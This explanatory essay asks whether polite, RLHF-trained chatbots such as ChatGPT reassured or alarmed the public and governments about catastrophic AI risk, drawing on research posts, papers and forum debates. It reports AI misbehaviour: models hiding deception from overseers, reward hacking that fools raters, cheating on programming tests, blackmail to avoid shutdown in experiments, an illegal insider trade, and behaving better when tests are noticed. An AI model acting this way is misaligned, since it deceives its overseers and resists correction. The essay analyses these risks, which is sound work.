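# How Well-Behaved Chatbots Changed Public and Government Views of AI Risk

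## How chatbots were trained to behave well, and two claims about the effect

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models, programs that produce text, which their developers have trained to answer people helpfully and politely. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how this good behaviour affected public opinion and government policy after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The reassurance claim is that polite, polished chatbots led people to think alignment was solved or easy. An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check it. The opposing wake-up claim is that widely used chatbots raised public and government concern by making advanced AI tangible. Much of the dispute is about catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

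### From base model to assistant

A chat assistant starts as a base model, a language model that its developers have trained only to predict the next word in a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web. A base model learns a great deal from this training, but it tends to continue a user's text rather than respond to it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law and some facts about the calendar for 2009.

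OpenAI showed the difference between a base model and an assistant by giving both the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, the company's base model at the time, responded with similar requests to explain the theory of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after further training, wrote that people went to the moon, took pictures and sent them back to earth so that everyone could see them. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random webpage. A list of similar requests is a plausible continuation, since the prompt might well come from a worksheet.

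The further training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a model to produce the answers that human raters prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT with a team of about 40 contractors.

1. *Examples.* Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This dataset held about 13,000 prompts.
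2. *Comparisons.* For another dataset of about 33,000 prompts, contractors looked at between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them.
3. *A reward model.* The researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. Training tunes it so that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal rewards mean a coin flip, and a lead of two points means that raters should prefer A about 88% of the time.
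4. *Reinforcement learning.* The assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. From each score the algorithm subtracts a penalty, β · log(p_new / p_old), which compares the probability of the answer under the new model with its probability under the model from the first step. The factor β sets how heavily drift counts.

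The penalty is included because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. An assistant trained too hard to maximize the reward model's scores gives answers that score well but are not good.

Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Raters even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post that announced the work, put the training at under 2% of the computing and data used for the base model, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. This matters for both claims because RLHF changed what ordinary people could see of the model far more than it changed the model's underlying abilities.

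RLHF is now one part of a longer process, according to Lambert, alongside newer training on problems, such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. He credits training on preferences largely with style and the reliable, warm manner that people now expect of an assistant.

### Usable, polite, aligned

OpenAI described the GPT-3 models it had trained this way as "aligned". Ouyang and colleagues conceded that the word had historically been vague, and adopted a working definition in which a model is aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. They mainly measured which answers the raters preferred. This is narrower than alignment in the sense given at the start, and the word can refer to three properties that are easy to confuse.

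A model is usable if it answers the question. GPT-3 failed at this with the moon landing and InstructGPT did not.

A model is polite if it avoids offence and refuses harmful requests. A usable model is not necessarily polite. InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm, and it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when researchers asked for it. This was because raters had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training. A model can also be polite without being usable, such as a chatbot that declines harmless questions.

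Alignment is harder to see than either, because it concerns what a system does when nobody can judge its behavior. RLHF trains on approval, and raters can approve of poor output. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the problems that no better version of RLHF could fully remove, since a model can exploit any difference between what is good and what raters judge to be good. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers used RLHF to teach a robotic hand to grasp an object, with human judges who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the judges' line of sight to the object instead of towards the object. The judges could not tell the difference, so they rewarded it.

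InstructGPT had a milder form of the same problem in language. Ouyang and colleagues asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It replied that there were many theories, that some experts thought a sock helped the brain come out of its altered state, and that no hard scientific evidence supported any of this. The answer is nonsense, though it is polite, balanced and fluent. The researchers suspected that the model hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows.

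Good manners are still some evidence of alignment. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, so some of the improvement that users noticed was real. But Ouyang and colleagues still called their models "neither fully aligned nor fully safe", and either an aligned model or one that has learned what raters like could produce a transcript of pleasant answers.

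### The release of ChatGPT

OpenAI put ChatGPT on the web on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) called it a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on slightly different data. Trainers now wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The company advertised that ChatGPT could admit mistakes, challenge false premises and reject inappropriate requests, and it credited RLHF with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful output. It also acknowledged that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding answers that were wrong, partly because reinforcement learning had "no source of truth" to train against. It said ChatGPT was wordy because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

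ChatGPT spread very fast. Fortune (2023) reported a million users within about five days. *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave 57 million by the end of December. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, according to an estimate by the investment bank UBS that Reuters reported in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023). TikTok had needed about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years, according to ITIF. The 100 million is an analysts' estimate, not a count published by OpenAI, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the argument here needs only the order of magnitude.

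Commentators disagreed about how much ChatGPT's good behaviour contributed to its success. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique used to train that behaviour, was already in commercial use. InstructGPT had become the default model for OpenAI's paying developers in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, and ChatGPT's base model had finished training early that year. In the discussion under his post, Christiano (2023), *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, argued that ChatGPT succeeded because it was built for conversation, was easy for anyone to try, and reached a public that had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training a model simply to imitate good dialogues, without reinforcement learning, would have had much the same effect. A critic in the same discussion replied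 that RLHF was close to the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that it let developers stop a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the main problem with earlier chatbots.

OpenAI changed the base model, the training and the interface together for ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's success alone cannot show which explanation is right. But the two explanations are related. Offering a free chatbot to the public is much riskier for a company if the model insults people, so good behaviour, however OpenAI obtained it, probably helped make a mass release possible.

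### The two claims, link by link

The reassurance claim has an ancestor in debates among alignment researchers. Christiano's post discusses the objection that RLHF "covers up problems" and gives people a false sense of security, which he rejects, defending the method as a first step towards harder problems. The people in that objection are mainly those who build and study AI. Applied to the public and to governments, the claim needs a longer chain:

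1. Training on human ratings removes most of the rude, erratic and openly harmful output that people would otherwise have seen.
2. Users therefore meet, day after day, an assistant that is helpful and courteous and that declines to do harm.
3. They take this conduct as evidence that developers know how to control AI, including the more powerful systems to come.
4. They worry less about catastrophic risk, and governments feel less pressure to act on it.

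The wake-up claim begins with the same training and goes the other way:

1. Training makes a capable model usable by people with no technical skill, and a free chat window puts it in front of tens of millions of them.
2. They find out at first hand that AI can do things they had thought were years away.
3. Warnings about still more powerful AI stop sounding like science fiction, and concern rises.
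4. Journalists and politicians respond, and the subject reaches the agenda of governments, as it did in 2023.

Christiano traced ChatGPT's impact to "a big mismatch between people's perceptions of LM [language model] abilities and reality". Another participant in that discussion said that a sudden run of AI breakthroughs, including ChatGPT, could worry ordinary people, make them more favourable to regulation and lead them to take scenarios about human-level AI more seriously. Christiano told TIME that the risks he had in mind had not yet appeared, but that it had become much easier to connect present systems to future risks. These are the opinions of people close to the subject, not measurements of anyone's beliefs.

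The weakest step in the reassurance claim is probably the inference that AI is under control because chatbots are polite. A person can enjoy a polite chatbot every day and draw no conclusion from it about AI in ten years' time. The wake-up claim is weak where it assumes that people who are impressed will become worried, because impressive technology also makes people enthusiastic. It is also weak where it links that worry to government action, because governments may have had other reasons to act.

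### Attention, worry and belief in control

The question of whether ChatGPT made people more or less afraid of AI mixes up three things that a chatbot can change in different directions.

Salience is how much attention an issue gets, whatever people think of it. Researchers measure it by counting news stories and by surveying people on how much they have heard about AI. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI in general or about a specific harm, such as lost jobs or human extinction. Perceived control is how far people believe developers or governments can keep AI doing what they intend.

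A hypothetical schoolteacher has no opinion about AI in 2021. By the spring of 2023 she reads about it every week and worries that her pupils are using it to write their essays, but she thinks talk of human extinction is silly because the chatbot on her laptop apologises whenever she corrects it. AI has become more salient to her and she is more concerned about one harm, but she also believes more strongly in human control and feels more at ease about catastrophe. Proponents of both the wake-up claim and the reassurance claim could cite her as evidence.

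The claims can also be true of different people or at different times. A minister who has just heard a researcher's warning may see ChatGPT as the first sign that the warning is serious, while most users, who ask it for everyday help such as recipes, may find it reassuring. A chatbot that alarmed people when it was new may calm them after three years of uneventful use.

The two claims are also compatible because they make different comparisons. The wake-up claim compares the world after ChatGPT with a world where no such chatbot had reached the public. The reassurance claim compares a polite chatbot with an equally capable one that was rude or erratic. ChatGPT could have raised concern a good deal and still have raised it less than an equally capable but ill-mannered chatbot would have. Polls from before and after November 2022 are therefore useful mainly for testing the wake-up claim. They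 provide little evidence about the effect of manners, because everyone who tried ChatGPT used the polite version. Testing the reassurance claim requires varying a chatbot's behaviour while keeping its ability the same, which an experimenter can do on purpose and an AI company sometimes does by accident.

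## The argument that polite behaviour hides an unsolved problem

The reassurance claim is that people take a chatbot's good manners as a sign that AI is under control. For that to be a mistake, two more things must be true. Some harmful behaviour must look acceptable to the raters, so that training on their approval fails to remove it or even rewards it. People who overrate a system's safety must also push less for deeper fixes than they would if its faults were obvious.

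Experiments on AI systems can test what training removes and what it leaves. Learning what onlookers conclude from polite behaviour requires studying people, and most writers who have made the argument simply assumed the answer.

### What approval removes and what it leaves

Hardly anyone disputes that training a model on human approval removes behaviour that looks bad. Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar wrote in *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* that until 2021 no company could have considered releasing a product like ChatGPT to ordinary consumers. GPT-3 could already write homework essays, but it repeated offensive stereotypes from its training data, even in response to a prompt as short as "Two Muslims walked into a". A couple of weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released a language model called Galactica and withdrew it within days because it tended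 to produce biased nonsense. Narayanan and his co-authors think RLHF has largely solved this problem for ordinary users, although people who set out to get offensive output can still trick a chatbot into producing it.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in August 2022 that the faults left after RLHF are harder to find. His essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* starts with how engineers normally work. They build something, see what goes wrong, fix it and try again. He then imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. The developers fix some errors, but they also find that they can stop the program from reporting errors at all, so the dashboard improves while customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way because the reward depends on what a human notices. He expects it to fix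 some problems and make the rest much less visible, so he called it "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes.

This can happen without a cunning AI. People systematically overlook certain things, and training on their approval selects for behaviour whose flaws they miss, even in a system as simple as the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp its object. Researchers call one form of the problem deceptive inflation, in which a system's performance looks better than it is. Scott Emmons, a doctoral student at UC Berkeley, discussed it with Filan (2024) in *33*, an episode of a podcast about AI risk.

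Harmful output can also look fine because nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines a user who asks a future model for a cheap fusion generator to power his house. The generator works and he shares the plans online, but someone later discovers that the design converts easily into a bomb. The model would have told him this if he had asked. Leaded petrol is a similar real case, since engines ran more smoothly on it and the damage to people took decades to show. These examples support the point that good-looking output can be harmful, but they are weaker as criticism of RLHF because the same problem could arise with any training method.

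Holden Karnofsky presented this argument as a story in *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. Companies use AI systems for customer service, some of which give false information, offer unsafe advice or insult people. Training makes these faults much rarer, and some observers celebrate that "the market takes care of it", since a product has to be safe to sell. Years later, far more capable systems fake research data and steal money through security holes. The companies respond with the same kind of training, and reported incidents fall again, but this time the systems have learned to avoid getting caught. One character points to a chart of falling incidents as proof of safety. Another replies that the chart would look the same if the systems had become more patient and better at hiding.

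Karnofsky tells this story to help readers picture the danger, and he thinks its details are very unlikely to come true. The complacent character in his debate works on building AI and has access to incident reports and the company's researchers. The story is therefore mainly about experts fooling themselves, and applying it to the public requires a further assumption about how ordinary people judge a chatbot.

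### How much politeness should change a person's mind

In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives three explanations for why a company might observe fewer deceptive incidents after changing its training. The systems may have become less deceptive, become better at deception, or learned to deceive only where nobody would catch them. All three would produce the same incident count, so the count alone doesn't show which is correct.

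Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives a way to measure the resulting error. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration. An observer starts out 50% confident that a certain AI system is aligned. She assumes that an aligned system would be polite in a given conversation 98% of the time, and that a misaligned one would be polite only 30% of the time. She has one conversation, and the system is polite. Her new estimate is

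(0.50 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.49 / 0.64 ≈ 77%.

Now suppose that the developer trained the system to be polite whatever else it had learned, so that even a misaligned system is polite 95% of the time. The same conversation then supports a much lower estimate:

(0.50 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.95) = 0.49 / 0.965 ≈ 51%.

The illusion in the reassurance claim is the gap of about 26 percentage points between the two. The observer is right about the behaviour she saw, but she misjudges how often a misaligned system would have behaved just as well.

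More conversations widen the gap, provided that each one counts as independent evidence:

| What the observer sees | Her estimate if she ignores the training | Her estimate if she allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| One polite conversation | 77% | 51% |
| Five polite conversations | 99.7% | 54% |
| One rude conversation | 3% | 29% |

Within a week of daily use, a user who ignores the training becomes almost certain that the chatbot is aligned, while the estimate of a user who allows for it has hardly moved from 50%. A rude conversation should lower both estimates a good deal, even after training, because an aligned system would so rarely produce one. Politeness never pushes either estimate below 50%, but on these numbers it is only weak evidence of safety once the training is taken into account.

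The example leaves out the important possibility that training might change a system's aims as well as its behaviour. If 50 of 100 systems were aligned and training made 25 of the other 50 aligned too, the starting estimate should be 75%, and a polite conversation would raise it to about 76%. The observer who ignored the training arrived at 77%, so she would be very close to right, but by luck.

The size of the illusion therefore depends on how much of the improvement comes from fixing problems and how much from hiding them. A commenter under Wentworth's essay objected that RLHF does some of each, and that Wentworth had written as though engineers' usual cycle of testing and fixing either works completely or fails completely. If success is a matter of degree, RLHF could move AI development some way towards safety before it stops helping, and nobody yet knows whether that is far enough.

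### The charge in full

The fullest case against RLHF is *RLHF is the worst possible thing done when facing the alignment problem*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned about AI risk write. According to a note at the top, the title may not be literally true, partly because someone else would probably have invented RLHF anyway, but it is "spiritually true".

The post is aimed at people who believe RLHF has shown alignment to be fairly tractable. It suggests that they think of alignment as a personality trait of a neural network, which shows in whether the network does things people like. On this view, training the network to do more of those things makes it more aligned, and developers only have to increase alignment faster than capability.

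The post rejects this picture because it predicts that AI will make conflict cheaper for states, gangs and scammers, until AI systems fight one another without restraint. To win, each system will have to pursue some goal by any means available, and nobody has come up with a goal that would be safe for a powerful system to pursue that way. Human raters would be too slow to do much about such a fight, and they could not tell whether a move meant to hurt an enemy would also hurt bystanders. The first systems to fight might also belong to a scammer and a hustler who had not trained them responsibly.

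These failings would only make RLHF useless, but the post also describes three "more sinister" effects that would make matters worse. RLHF makes AI more useful, so companies adopt it and AI advances faster. People think RLHF might solve alignment. RLHF also hides the problems that alignment researchers could otherwise have worked on.

The post offers the least support for its reassurance claim, which is that people think RLHF might solve alignment. Someone who believes in the personality trait will conclude that alignment needs no further work as long as AI systems act in ways people approve of. This does harm if believers neglect the problem or hinder those working on it, which the post describes as likely. The post names no one who reasoned this way and gives no evidence of how common the belief is.

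The post suggests measuring progress in alignment by AI's overall effect on society and ignoring whether individual outputs seem good, because RLHF exists "to make AI actions look good and not bad to you". To show why the overall effect matters, it compares two uses of RLHF: training an AI moderator that removes spam from a website, and training spambots that sound more human and sell more products. The post assumes general agreement that the spambots are easier to build.

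Commenters mostly criticized the forecast. One pointed out that there is already plenty of conflict between parties who are nothing like single-minded maximizers, and that others tend to band together against anyone who fights without limits. Another doubted that the inventors of RLHF had ever meant it to give AI good values, and thought the real disagreement was about how AI becomes dangerous. Neither objection weakens the reassurance claim much, because that claim doesn't depend on the forecast. Someone who expects no wars between AI systems can still think that pleasant chatbots mislead people about harder problems.

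### Whether visible faults would have forced deeper fixes

Paul Christiano had answered an earlier form of this argument in January 2023, in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He agreed that some output looks fine but is bad, but he denied that RLHF stops researchers from studying such output. He argued that they can still train models without RLHF, or train a model with weak human judges and have stronger judges check the results. He thought RLHF also helped this research, because it produces realistic examples of the failures that matter most, in which a model misleads or overpowers the people overseeing it.

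In reply to the "false sense of security" objection, he argued that if developers had not used RLHF, they would have dealt with rude and erratic output by adopting RLHF a little later or by using cruder methods. Either way, embarrassing output would not have driven them to solve the deep problem. He wrote that the objection rests on "an unreasonably optimistic model about how superficial problems force people into pursuing deep fixes".

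Wentworth agrees with much of this but draws the opposite conclusion about RLHF. In the discussion under his own essay, he argued that customers notice problems in AI products, engineers log them, and companies train them away, all without help from alignment researchers. He inferred that alignment researchers gain nothing by working on RLHF, whereas Christiano inferred that their work on it does no great harm. Both expect companies to remove the faults that people can easily see.

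Christiano's reply is persuasive about researchers and companies, but it has little bearing on the public. He compares a world with RLHF to one with cruder methods that work about as well. Chatbots are polite in both worlds, so users see much the same behaviour and draw the same conclusions, right or wrong. If Christiano is right, RLHF research is not to blame for any false reassurance, because chatbots would have become polite without it, but this leaves open whether their politeness does falsely reassure people.

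His argument also depends on the cruder methods working nearly as well, which commenters disputed. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, misbehaved in February 2023, one critic took this as a demonstration of what happens without RLHF, based on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Others thought Microsoft had done the cruder training badly. Another commenter suggested that the two kinds of training differ modestly in the quality of their good answers and more in how well they prevent bad ones. If so, the choice of method affects how much misbehaviour the public sees, at least for a while.

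The two cases also differ in how people can respond to a fault. Christiano doubts that engineers who see one will do more than patch it. Voters and officials can ask for licences, liability rules or a delay, even if nobody has found a deep technical fix. But part of his scepticism applies to them too, since a politician angry about an offensive chatbot may well be satisfied with a better filter.

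Christiano mentioned the public when he discussed a related complaint, that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so speeds it up. He compared holding back improvements to AI to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters oppose new ones. Either tactic might keep people opposed, but it would make the taxes or the AI worse. He also warned that without RLHF people would take longer to recognize what AI can do, and would face a more abrupt change once they realized their mistake. Someone could accept both arguments against keeping chatbots unpleasant on purpose and still believe that pleasant ones give a misleading picture.

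In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, admired Christiano's essay but thought it only partly faced up to the consequences of Christiano's own work. Nielsen argued that practical alignment work makes AI more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and "far more palatable to governments". He compared it to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb goes off. If bombs exploded at random, he reasoned, nobody would build them, and there would be no nuclear threat. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that people could easily get to do terrible things, Nielsen wrote, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of the New York Times.

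That remark is a problem for the reassurance claim, even though Nielsen is a critic of RLHF. The claim relies on a comparison with an ill-mannered chatbot that is widely used and alarms the public day after day. Nielsen guesses that such a chatbot would have attracted little attention, and Meta's withdrawal of Galactica suggests that a company might not even keep one online. Without a polite ChatGPT, the public might hardly have thought about AI, which is closer to what the wake-up claim assumes.

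*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes how politeness could weaken pressure on governments without anyone holding a false belief. Nielsen regards alignment work as safety that the market supplies. Companies provide it because users, governments and the media like the results, and he expects this to continue as systems become more capable. The market does not supply protection against other people using the same techniques to build dangerous systems. Meanwhile, the benefits of AI are real and early problems do get solved, so people who warn of catastrophe will "keep seeming wrong" in the short term. An official need not believe that researchers have solved alignment to do nothing, as long as she sees no problem that requires action. This argument assumes less about human psychology than the reassurance claim does, and is therefore harder to test with a survey about beliefs.

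### The case for taking good behaviour seriously

Optimists can argue that chatbots behave well across a huge range of situations, including many that no trainer planned for. This is a better argument than claiming that politeness proves alignment. Narayanan and colleagues observed that trained models can sometimes recognize a harmful use that their developers had not considered. The models often identify what matters morally in a situation about as well as "a really good philosophy PhD student". This would be surprising if training had only taught them to avoid a list of forbidden phrases.

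Variety matters because small differences in how often aligned and misaligned systems behave well add up over independent tests. Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose the observer tests the system in 20 different kinds of situation and it behaves well in all of them. An aligned system would do this about 67% of the time (0.98 to the 20th power), and a misaligned system that its developers had trained to be polite would do so about 36% of the time. Her estimate of the chance that the system is aligned rises from 50% to about 65%, even though she has allowed for the training from the start.

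The 20 tests may not be independent, however. A system that behaves well whenever people are watching will pass all of them for the same reason, so the extra 19 add almost no evidence. Karnofsky called this the King Lear problem, after the king who gave his kingdom to the two daughters who flattered him and learned what they thought of him only once he had no power left. He also gave the example of Volkswagen, which programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, so the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could test the cars there, but nobody can safely test how an AI system behaves when it has a real opportunity to take control from humans.

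Even an AI that is not faking good behaviour might stop behaving well in new circumstances. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, made this point on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to food. Humans evolved a taste for sweet and fatty things, which led their ancestors to eat healthily because of what was available. After people invented fast food and Oreos, the same taste led them to eat badly. Soares expects the helpfulness of present AI to diverge from what its developers want in a similar way once AI has many more options. The analogy shows how a good record can mislead, but not how likely this is for any particular system.

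*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* concedes to the optimists that people could still understand what the models of its time were doing by reviewing their work directly. Help from another model was useful for some transcripts, but only because they were so long. The unsolved problem is how to make sure that models behave well for the right reasons, so that they will also behave well where nobody can check. Good conduct under review is therefore evidence of how models will behave in similar situations, but that evidence becomes weaker as the situations become less similar.

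Narayanan and his co-authors, who praise RLHF as warmly as anyone, agree about that limit. They advise against relying on model alignment to prevent catastrophic risks unless a fundamental breakthrough produces new techniques. They are also fairly calm about AI systems going rogue, because they think society must first prepare for malicious people using AI, and they see no reason to think a rogue system would be more capable than those people. Their calm does not come from chatbots' politeness, so a lack of worry about AI catastrophe does not by itself show that a polite chatbot has fooled someone.

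### Is ordinary use already safe?

A 2023 discussion on the same forum addressed a narrower question: *Is behavioral safety "solved" in non-adversarial conditions?* Under the post's definitions, a model is behaviourally safe if it avoids obviously bad things such as lying, stealing, breaking the law or promoting hatred, and does its best to be helpful and friendly. Conditions are non-adversarial if a typical user is trying in good faith to use the AI in an approved way. The problem counts as solved if failures are vanishingly rare or easy to patch.

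The writer answered yes, based on "gut and vibes". Sydney was the one notable exception he knew of, and he accepted the theory that it had lacked RLHF. Every other case of misbehaviour he had heard of since then involved users trying to provoke it. He thought this was a critical milestone that the AI safety community should recognize, but warned that a system could work perfectly for well-meaning users and still be far from safe.

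A commenter replied that the answer was "obviously no", because language models constantly state falsehoods with confidence. The commenter noted that people call these hallucinations and treat them as a separate matter, even though developers had used RLHF partly to make models truthful. The writer changed his mind and added a retraction to the post. He explained that he would trust a chatbot to be friendly to his grandmother but would worry that she might learn false things from it. He had overlooked the problem because he already knew that chatbots were unreliable and did not use them where accuracy mattered, so he saw few errors.

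His retraction illustrates the reassurance argument on a small scale. He cared about AI safety and had defined his terms, yet he still judged chatbots by the conduct he happened to see. A fluent false answer looks fine to anyone who does not check it. The episode also shows that this sort of error is easy to correct, since a single comment was enough. Users can discover hallucinations for themselves by looking something up, but the faults that worry Wentworth and Karnofsky might not come to light that way.

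Another commenter rejected the correction, arguing that lying requires knowing that the answer is wrong, and that a confused model giving a wrong answer may be doing the best it can. The commenter was more troubled by a finding about GPT-4's calibration. When the base model gave an answer a 70% chance of being right, the answer was right about 70% of the time. After RLHF, the model's confidence matched its accuracy less well. On that measure, training on approval had made the model less trustworthy in a way that a casual user could hardly notice.

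Others doubted that the question mattered much for catastrophic risk. One commenter thought the answer was either "yes, but irrelevant" or impossible to know until too late, since rare prompts from well-meaning users might fall outside what the training covered. Another considered the record good news but not strong evidence that people could stop working hard on AI safety. This commenter put the chance that methods like these would help make a superintelligent AI safe at around 30%, and thought it more likely that GPT-4's guardrails would be about as relevant to such a system as the guardrails on industrial robots.

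## Whether people take a chatbot's manner as proof of safety

The reassurance claim depends most on its third step, in which people infer from a chatbot's good behaviour that developers know how to control AI. This step is easiest to examine in AI researchers, because they have explained their reasoning at length. For everyone else, the evidence comes from surveys and from experiments in which researchers change how a chatbot talks and then ask people how much they trust it.

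### Researchers who decided that alignment is easy

In late 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. Its argument is mostly about the tools developers have, though the title might sound like a conclusion drawn from using ChatGPT. Byrnes (2023), an AI safety researcher, quoted several steps of the argument in a reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Pope and Belrose argued that developers can observe and change everything inside a neural network, whereas parents can only reward and punish a child from the outside. They added that developers can reset an AI's memory and repeat a test exactly. They also argued that an AI could not keep a secret plan to kill someone, because training would dismantle the circuits that held the plan and turn them into something that improved its performance.

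Byrnes is much more pessimistic than Pope and Belrose, but he credited them with better reasons than "ooh, chatGPT is cool!" His main objection was that they used the properties of current language models as direct evidence about future AI. He expects powerful AI to work more like a brain and to keep learning. Developers could not repeat a test on such a system, because it would already have changed. He found many of the optimistic points and many of the pessimistic ones plausible if future AI is trained much as chatbots are.

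Two shorter replies disputed the inference from good results to good aims. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* argued that training produces systems whose output gets a thumbs-up from raters, which are not necessarily the systems the raters would prefer. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* compared the essay's confidence in present methods to that of someone who trains squirrels to reproduce, sees them do it well, and doubts that they would ever invent birth control. Squirrels would not have invented it yet in either case, so the fact that they haven't is weak evidence that they never would.

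Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, comes closer to treating an AI's manner as evidence of safety. In his essay *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, he writes that AIs are "really nice and somewhat naive", and that they get better at following their developers' intentions as they get smarter. He contrasts this with the classic fear that training an AI towards imperfect targets will give it values that humans don't share.

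Garriga-Alonso supports this impression with experiments. In one, an AI trading agent under pressure from its managers made an illegal trade on inside information. He thinks the agent had inferred that its managers wanted the trade, and points out that it almost never misbehaved when its instructions strongly discouraged misbehavior. In another, researchers trained a model against a lie detector that reads the model's internal activity, and the rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%. As further evidence, he says that nobody has ever observed a model planning to take over the world in the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

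Garriga-Alonso described himself as fairly but not fully convinced. The biggest objection he saw was that current AI may behave well only because it is too weak to take over. He replied that such systems are also too weak to hide plans for a takeover, so any such plans should have shown up in their written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for today's models, but it gets weaker as models become better at concealment. He still wanted researchers to do the obvious alignment work and watch for warning signs.

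He told Transformer, for its early 2026 article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that he had quit his AI safety job in December because there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. Critics of RLHF had warned that good behaviour would lead people to neglect the problem, and he stopped working on it partly because models behaved well. If he is right, his decision was sensible. The same article reported that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. He too found current models more aligned than he had expected.

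### A more limited conclusion from the laboratories

Jan Leike, who had moved from OpenAI to lead alignment science at Anthropic, titled a 2026 post *Alignment is not solved* and added in the subtitle that it "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025, when several companies' models were lying, cheating on programming tests or, in experiments, blackmailing people to avoid shutdown. By the end of that year he was more optimistic than he had ever been.

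The main reason was a test called automated auditing. Researchers give one AI, the auditor, a scenario to explore, such as one where the AI being tested can prevent its imminent shutdown only by letting people come to harm. The auditor tries to provoke that AI into misbehaving, and a third AI judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect, but the best available. The model Anthropic released in September 2025 did much better on this test than its May models, and the November model did better still. He also counted users' opinions of the models as evidence, but only as a supplement to the audits.

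Leike considered whether models behaved well because they could tell they were being tested. His team estimated the size of this effect by looking inside the models. They also found and removed a set of training data that had made one model much more likely to suspect it was being tested. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. Leike concluded that awareness of tests had played a fairly minor part in the improvement at Anthropic, and declined to speak for other companies' models. A user impressed by a chatbot's good manners would also need to know how often a misaligned system would behave just as well, and usually can't find out.

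He leaves the hardest part unresolved. People can still read and understand what current models do, so he describes today's work as alignment "on easy mode". Once models do things people can't follow, many current methods will no longer work as they do now. He hopes to build an AI that is as good as humans at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, while humans can still check its work.

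Other researchers accept the observation about current models but still worry about future ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". It even considers it a close call whether to choose the ideals of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, or those of a median human, meaning what each would want after much more knowledge and reflection. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks much will break down once models far exceed human ability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

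These researchers treat behaviour as evidence about alignment, but most of them look at far more than courtesy, including audits, written reasoning and the model's internals, and they distinguish current AI from superhuman AI. Because they are a handful of people who chose to publish their views, they can't show how common this reasoning is, even among experts. Someone who knows AI only through a chat window has none of this other evidence, and might rely more on the chatbot's manners or never think about alignment at all.

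### What the public believes about control

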